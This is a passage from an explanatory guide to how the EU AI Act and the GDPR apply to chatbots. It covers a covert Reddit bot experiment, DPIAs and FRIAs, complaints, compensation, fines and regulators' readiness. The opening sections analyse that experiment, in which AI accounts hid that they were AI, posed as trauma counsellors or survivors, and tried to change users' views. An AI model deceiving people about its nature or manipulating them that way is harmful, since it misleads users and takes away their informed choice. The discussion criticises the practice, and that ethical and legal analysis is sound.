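One objection is that the experiment took place on a public forum, not in a laboratory. That would matter under Article 2(8), which limits real-world testing, but Article 2(6) contains no such limit. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* points out that the lines between laboratory and real-world testing, and between science and commerce, are often blurred, and warns of misuse.

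A regulator could argue instead that work that ignores basic ethical standards isn't scientific research. Recital 25 calls for all research to follow recognised ethical standards, and the EDPB treats ethical standards as one of its six factors under the GDPR. The argument is reasonable, but it is uncertain because the recital does not say that researchers who break those standards lose the exclusion.

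If the research exclusion did not apply, the team would breach Article 50(1). The Article 5 ban on manipulative AI would be harder to apply because it requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it. Changing someone's mind about a tax would rarely meet that threshold, but an AI posing as a trauma counsellor might meet it if it misled an actual survivor.

The GDPR, which can also cover a foreign university, would probably create more legal problems for the team than the AI Act. Users received no privacy notice before they replied to the bots, and guessing their political views creates special category data.

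### Whether researchers should ever hide the AI

The best argument for undisclosed AI is that researchers cannot study some questions without it. People who want to manipulate a forum will not announce their bots, so an experiment with labelled bots may reveal little about the danger of hidden ones. The Zurich researchers argued that the benefits of their study outweighed its risks, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*.

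Nearly all participants in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's UK experiment knew they were talking to AI, even without a label. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when people believe they are talking to a person, which is what the Zurich researchers wanted to find out.

The main argument against studying people without their knowledge is that they should decide for themselves whether to take part in research. The bioethicist Samia Hurst told Horizons that participants provide a service and must therefore know about the risks, even low ones. The Reddit users could not refuse, and some may have confided in an AI they thought was a person. The forum also banned undisclosed AI, so its users had particular reason to expect human replies.

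Secret experiments can also harm later research. Users who suspect that any reply could come from a researcher's bot may stop answering honestly or leave, and volunteer moderators may refuse to work with universities. Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, call the Zurich experiment unethical but defend the need for experiments that serve the public.

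Not telling people that a chatbot is AI is much easier to justify in the 400-person study, whose participants have protections that the Reddit users lacked. The participants know that they are in a study and that the researchers are holding something back. They can leave, they learn the truth the same day, and they can have their data deleted.

Researchers could study a forum in a similar way. With the moderators' permission, they could recruit users who agree that some accounts they meet over the next month may be AI, and that they will not learn which ones until the end. Bots would reply only to these users, in a closed part of the forum, and would not pose as survivors or counsellors. The participants would be more suspicious than ordinary users, so the experiment might underestimate how persuasive hidden AI is. This is a real limitation, but researchers can report it and allow for it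 when they interpret the results.

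## Impact assessments, complaints and penalties

Under the GDPR, an organisation must be able to prove that it complies, so a missing document can be a breach even if nobody has suffered harm. From December 2027, the AI Act will require further documents for high-risk systems. The loan assistant also needs a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) under Article 35 of the GDPR and a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) under Article 27 of the AI Act.

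### The two impact assessments

| | DPIA | FRIA |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The controller | Certain deployers of Annex III systems: public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to assess creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices for life or health insurance |
| When | Before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for people | Before the first use of the system |
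| What it contains | The processing and its purposes; why it is necessary and proportionate; the risks; the safeguards | How, how long and how often the deployer will use the system; who is affected; likely harms; human oversight; what happens if harm occurs, including how people can complain |
| Who sees it | The data protection authority, if a high risk remains or it asks | The market surveillance authority, which must receive the results |
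| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 December 2027 |

The bank needs a DPIA because Article 35 specifically requires one for automated evaluations that lead to decisions with significant effects. The article also requires one for large-scale use of special category data, such as the health data a symptom checker uses. For other cases, the EDPB's predecessor listed nine warning signs, two of which are usually enough to require a DPIA. A university study of how 400 people discuss their health with a chatbot shows at least two, sensitive data and new technology, so the university should write a DPIA.

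The duty to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) covers a benefits office but not a private employer that ranks job applicants with AI, unless the employer provides public services. It also does not cover a hospital's symptom checker that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. The exemption for older high-risk systems may also apply to a bank whose scoring system is already in use.

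A useful DPIA describes specific risks. For the loan assistant, one risk is that a credit report still includes a repaid loan and the assistant refuses someone who should have been accepted. The bank would estimate how likely and serious this is, add a safeguard, such as showing applicants the figures before scoring them, and judge the remaining risk. If that risk is still high, Article 36 requires the bank to consult the data protection authority before launch. The authority normally has eight weeks to reply and can take six more for complex cases.

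The EDPB published a template for impact assessments in April 2026, as announced in its *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026). The template covers risks from design choices as well as from accidents and unlawful acts, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Data Protection Board opened consultation on template* (2026). Organisations using it also record the data protection officer's advice and, where appropriate, the views of the people affected, then formally decide whether to approve the processing, approve it with conditions, reject it or refer it to the authority. Consultation closed on 9 June. National authorities will adopt the final version or make their own templates compatible with it, but EDPB (2026) encourages organisations to use the draft in the meantime.

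The FRIA template is newer, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft until 15 January 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Unlike the EDPB's template, it will be compulsory for the deployers it covers.

A bank can write most of both assessments together, because both describe the system, the people affected and the risk of discrimination. The DPIA also has to justify the use of each kind of data, while the FRIA has to explain how loan officers will oversee the system and handle complaints. Since the AI Omnibus, Article 27(4) has let a deployer refer to or copy the parts of its DPIA that already meet an FRIA requirement.

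EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) warns that this could become a shortcut that limits FRIAs to data protection risks. The text does not permit that, because a deployer can refer only to what its DPIA covers. But a bank could write a thorough account of data security and only two sentences on how a refusal affects someone who needs a car to get to work. Whether authorities accept that will depend on how closely they read what they receive.

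The public will see little of either document beyond the summaries that public authorities will have to put in the EU database when they register their use of a high-risk system. Banks have no such duty, so benefit claimants will be able to read more about a benefits office's system than borrowers can about a bank's.

### The records an inspector would ask for

| Question about the loan assistant | Records | Needed from |
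|---|---|---|
| What data does the bank use, and why? | Register of processing activities; reasons for each legal basis; proof of consent | Now |
| What did customers know? | Every version of the privacy notice and the chat's opening message, with dates and screenshots | Now |
| What risks did the bank foresee? | DPIA; later also the FRIA | Now; 2 December 2027 |
| Why did this applicant get a refusal? | Inputs, model version, score, explanation and any human review | Now |
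| Who else handles the data, and what has gone wrong? | Contracts with processors; log of data breaches | Now |
| How does the bank support its staff's AI literacy? | Training materials and attendance | Now |
| Does the system meet the high-risk requirements? | Technical documentation, test results, instructions and declaration of conformity | 2 December 2027 |
| Who oversees it? | Overseers' names, training and powers; automatic logs | 2 December 2027 |

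Neither law prescribes every item in this form. For instance, Article 50 does not mention screenshots, but without them a bank would struggle to prove what its chat window showed on an earlier date. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years after the system reaches the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified documentation form.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) draws on the regulator's supervision of AI between 2021 and 2025 and has a chapter on good documentation and common pitfalls.

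According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, national authorities can obtain data sets and source code, though the Act allows access to source code only when other checks are not enough. Under the amendments by the European Parliament and Council, the AI Office can also enter a company's premises, copy its records and question its staff.

### Where a refused or misled person can complain

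When the loan assistant refuses someone, the bank is usually the best place to start, because it can correct a mistake fastest. The person can ask for an explanation, a correction and a human review in the same message. The GDPR does not require them to contact the bank first, so they can go straight to an authority or a court. In 2023, the CJEU confirmed that they can go to both at the same time.

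| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Where to complain | The data protection authority where the person lives or works, or where the breach happened | The national market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for systems it supervises |
| Who can complain | The person affected, or a non-profit body acting for them | Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach |
| Time limit | Depends on national law | None in the Act |
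| What the authority owes them | An investigation, and news of its progress or outcome within three months | To take the complaint into account |
| If the authority does nothing | They can take it to court | The Act provides no specific remedy |

People can lose the right to complain by missing national time limits. In Austria, a person must complain to the data protection authority within a year of learning of the problem and within three years of the event. An applicant who learns of a problem and then exchanges letters with a bank for 14 months before complaining is too late.

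Under the three-month rule, the authority must update people on their complaint but need not have decided it by then. Cases that involve several countries can take years. New procedural rules will apply from April 2027 and normally give the lead authority 15 months to propose a decision. People also cannot insist on a fine. The CJEU held in 2024 that an authority may decide against corrective measures if the company has already fixed the problem.

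A customer who believed that "Sofia" was a bank employee has grounds to complain to a national authority under Article 50 of the AI Act. A complaint about ChatGPT would go to the AI Office, because OpenAI developed both the chatbot and its underlying model. The AI Office also supervises very large online search engines, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as one (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). The AI Office has an online complaint tool and a separate one for whistleblowers, and it treats what they submit as confidential (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*).

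If a national authority asks the AI Office to act, the AI Office must say within four months whether it will. No such deadline applies to complaints from individuals, so it may be worth sending these to the national authority as well.

### When compensation is available

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation through the courts if they can show a breach, damage and a causal link between the two. A company avoids liability only if it proves that it was not in any way responsible. Data protection authorities do not award compensation under the GDPR.

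Financial loss is the simpler kind of damage. If the bank unlawfully refused someone a loan and they paid €400 more in interest elsewhere, they can claim the €400. They must show that the bank would have granted the loan if it had followed the law.

The CJEU has ruled many times on compensation for non-material damage, such as distress. *Österreichische Post* (2023) concerned a man who was upset that Austria's postal service, in estimating people's political leanings, had linked him to a party he did not support. The Court held that a GDPR breach alone does not entitle anyone to compensation, but that national courts may not require the damage to reach a minimum level of seriousness.

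Under later rulings, fear that someone will misuse leaked data can count as damage if it is well founded, but a purely hypothetical risk cannot. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank employee sent a message about a job applicant's salary expectations to the wrong person. The Court accepted that feelings such as worry or annoyance can be damage if the person proves them and shows that the breach caused them. Compensation is meant to repair the harm, not to punish, so a court may not increase the amount because the company behaved badly.

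An applicant who waited four months for an explanation has a claim for damages only if the delay harmed them, for example by causing months of worry about an unknown entry in their credit file. Awards are often small, and the €3,000 that the Bayreuth court awarded in a SCHUFA case is towards the upper end. For many people, suing will cost more than they could win.

The AI Act contains no right to compensation. A customer misled by "Sofia" may have a claim under consumer law or national liability law, but would have to show the loss the deception caused. The Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, argues that the Commission has neglected the subject, and other members have proposed adding liability rules to the Act, as Uuk reports.

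The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective symptom checker will be able to claim for physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm without proving that the company was negligent. The Directive does not cover purely financial losses, such as those from a refused loan.

Consumer organisations can also sue on behalf of many people. Article 110 of the AI Act, which added the Act to the EU's rules on collective actions, has applied since 27 July 2026. Collective actions could matter most for missing AI notices, where each customer's loss is too small to justify an individual lawsuit.

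### The maximum fines

For most companies, the cap on a fine is a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Act sets the cap at the lower figure for small and medium-sized enterprises, but the GDPR has no such rule.

| Breach | Percentage and fixed sum | Turnover of €800 million | Small firm, turnover of €5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: banned practices | 7% or €35 million | €56 million | €350,000 |
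| AI Act: Article 50 and most high-risk duties | 3% or €15 million | €24 million | €150,000 |
| AI Act: misleading an authority | 1% or €7.5 million | €8 million | €50,000 |
| GDPR: legal basis, people's rights, automated decisions | 4% or €20 million | €32 million | €20 million |
| GDPR: missing DPIA or poor records | 2% or €10 million | €16 million | €10 million |

The AI Omnibus kept the AI Act's percentages but extended the lower cap to small mid-caps, which are companies that have fewer than 750 employees and stay below certain financial limits. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the cap for breaching Article 50 fell from €15 million to €3 million. The company still faces the higher figure for banned practices.

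Actual fines are usually far lower than these maximums, as the €492,000 fine in Hamburg shows. Both laws require fines to be proportionate, so an authority could not lawfully fine a firm with a turnover of €5 million €20 million for an ordinary breach. If the same conduct breaks both laws, the total must also be proportionate. An order to stop using a system may cost a company more than the fine. In September 2026, the EDPB adopted guidelines on how fines relate to such orders and other corrective powers.

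The penalty for a missing FRIA depends on each member state's law, because Article 27 is not on the AI Act's list of breaches that carry the 3% cap. The AI Office, however, can impose fines up to that cap for breaches of any provision that applies to the companies it supervises. It can also charge them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day they ignore an order, or about €110,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €800 million. A company can instead offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding and use to close the case.

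Under both laws, member states decide whether to fine public authorities. Germany generally doesn't fine them under the GDPR, so a benefits office there could break the same rule as the bank and receive only an order or a reprimand.

### How ready the authorities are

Every member state has had a data protection authority for years. The AI Act also requires each state to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which approves the bodies that certify systems. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had designated both. Another 12 had made partial progress, and six had designated neither, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

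Other counts from the spring were no higher. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight national contact points on the Commission's list in March, three of them marked as awaiting a final national decision. The numbers may have risen since. A designated authority may also lack the staff to investigate, so nine probably overstates how many countries had a working system in June.

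The duties apply even where there is no authority to enforce them, but a misled customer may have nowhere to send a complaint under the AI Act. Until that changes, they can complain to the consumer protection authority, or to the data protection authority if the problem also involves their data.

The two kinds of authority will often have to oversee the same tool. Member states must normally make the financial supervisor responsible for a bank's high-risk credit system under the AI Act, while the data protection authority enforces the GDPR. For AI that influences elections, such as a voting-advice tool, the Act assigns oversight to the data protection authority or an equally independent body.

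Under the amended Article 77, a data protection authority or equality body that wants a bank's AI Act documents asks the market surveillance authority, which must obtain them from the bank if necessary. The authorities must also help each other and exchange information. EDRi counts Article 77 among the safeguards that the AI Omnibus weakened or complicated. The extra step is an obstacle in a country with no market surveillance authority, though regulators keep any power they already have to demand documents directly. At a meeting in Dublin in July, the EDPB called for a clear legal basis for sharing information between regulators, according to a notice carried with *DMA and GDPR*, a page from AZOP, Croatia's data protection authority.

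### Enforcement since August and the joint guidelines

Authorities have been able to enforce Article 50 since 2 August 2026. The most prominent action since then falls under the rules for general-purpose models rather than Article 50. Uuk reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents their models caused, how these affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

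The AI Office may have to choose between pursuing such cases and pursuing missing chatbot notices. Its AI safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report that Uuk summarises. The Commission has also drafted detailed rules for the AI Office's proceedings on AI systems, and the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the newsletter, commented on them in its *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*. For now, a chatbot provider's strongest reason to comply with Article 50 is probably that anyone can spot a missing notice.

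Companies are also waiting for guidelines from the Commission and the EDPB on how the GDPR and the AI Act fit together. In March, an EU official said the guidelines would include practical examples and would not wait for changes to the two laws (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments*). The draft had not appeared by June, when IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that it could come out soon and that a final version was possible by the end of the year. The guidelines are due to cover transparency, among other subjects. A bank planning a combined DPIA and FRIA should look for the draft before choosing a format.
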